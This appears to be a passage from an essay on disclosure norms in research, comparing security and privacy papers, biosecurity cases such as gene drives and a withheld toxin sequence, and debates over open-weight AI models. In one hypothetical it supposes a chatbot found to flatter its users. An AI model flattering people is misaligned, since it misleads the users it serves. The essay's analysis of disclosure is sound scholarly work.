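Researchers told everyone responsible in 70% of the security papers and 21% of the privacy papers. Including papers where they told only some of those responsible raises the shares to 74% and 37%. The samples are small, and the privacy papers probably lean towards legal questions because Koch and colleagues searched for the names of European and Californian privacy laws. Some researchers may also have warned a company without mentioning it in the paper. But the gap is large enough to suggest that the two fields' customs really do differ.

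The conferences' own rules are consistent with this. Where they asked for disclosure, they never explicitly required it for privacy problems, though some early versions were ambiguous.

Suppose a researcher discovers that a children's game sends each player's location to an advertising company. If the game's maker did this on purpose, it would learn nothing new from a private report and would gain time to prepare excuses. Parents could protect their children by deleting the game, but only if they knew about the tracking. Secrecy would therefore mostly help the game's maker, just as it would mostly help a chatbot's developer if the researcher had found that the chatbot flatters its users.

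Koch and colleagues raise other difficulties. Security researchers can assume that somebody will eventually abuse an open vulnerability, but breaking a privacy law doesn't always hurt anyone, and the law differs between countries. A researcher can see a phone send its location to an advertising company, but not what the company does with it. Finding out might require sending false data to the company's servers, with unpredictable results.

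Choosing whom to tell is also a political decision, because a privacy breach may lead to a fine. One team in the sample avoided regulators because it did not want to harm developers financially. Another wrote to 23 companies and drew on research showing that website owners respond better to letters that mention fines. Koch and colleagues worry that compulsory reporting would force researchers to choose between being activists and being enforcers. Companies might also take less care if they expected researchers to warn them of every mistake.

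Some security researchers didn't disclose either, and two explained why. In one case, the newest version of the software had already fixed the bugs. In the other, the flaws were in anonymous programs on a blockchain (a shared public ledger), and the researchers could not identify anyone to tell. So even in security, the disclosure norm weakens when there is nobody to notify.

### What caution costs

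A gene drive is a genetic change that spreads through a wild population faster than ordinary inheritance allows. Marks notes that the biologist Kevin Esvelt told nobody about the idea, not even his adviser, until he was sure that the technique favoured defence. His caution was admirable, but it meant that nobody else could check his reasoning. A less careful scientist could have followed the same procedure and reached the wrong conclusion.

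Secrecy can also make a danger look worse than it is. In 2013 researchers who reported a new type of botulinum toxin withheld its genetic sequence because they believed no antitoxin worked against it. Later tests showed that an existing antitoxin worked. Withholding the sequence was reasonable given what they believed, but wider access might have corrected the belief sooner.

The organisation that withholds an AI finding is often a company with a product to sell. A developer that publishes nothing about a model's dangerous ability could be protecting the public, hiding a weak safeguard or keeping a discovery from competitors, and outsiders would have trouble telling which.

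Caution also gives power to whoever controls access. Brooks (2025), in *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier*, warns of "digital feudalism", in which people can't inspect, adapt or control the services they depend on. *Open Questions On Open Weights* argues that only an open-weight model can truly belong to its user, but accepts that criminals can use it too. *Open models, narrow interests, hard questions* calls open models a "lifeline" for university researchers, though it concedes that regulation may be easier when there are a few large companies that victims can hold liable.

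These arguments are about releasing whole models, so they don't show that anyone should publish a working jailbreak or a list of redesigned toxins. Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma (2024), in *Open-Access AI*, doubt that open weights can fully solve problems of accountability and democratic control. Someone who downloads a model can test its behaviour, but the parameters alone don't reveal what data the developer used or which risks it discussed internally.

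Zellers saw a problem with his team's power over the release of Grover. The team alone had set the rules for access, and another group could have released a larger generator the next day under different rules. The researchers who redesigned toxins let an outside organisation decide who gets access. For most AI findings, the people who made the discovery still decide for themselves.
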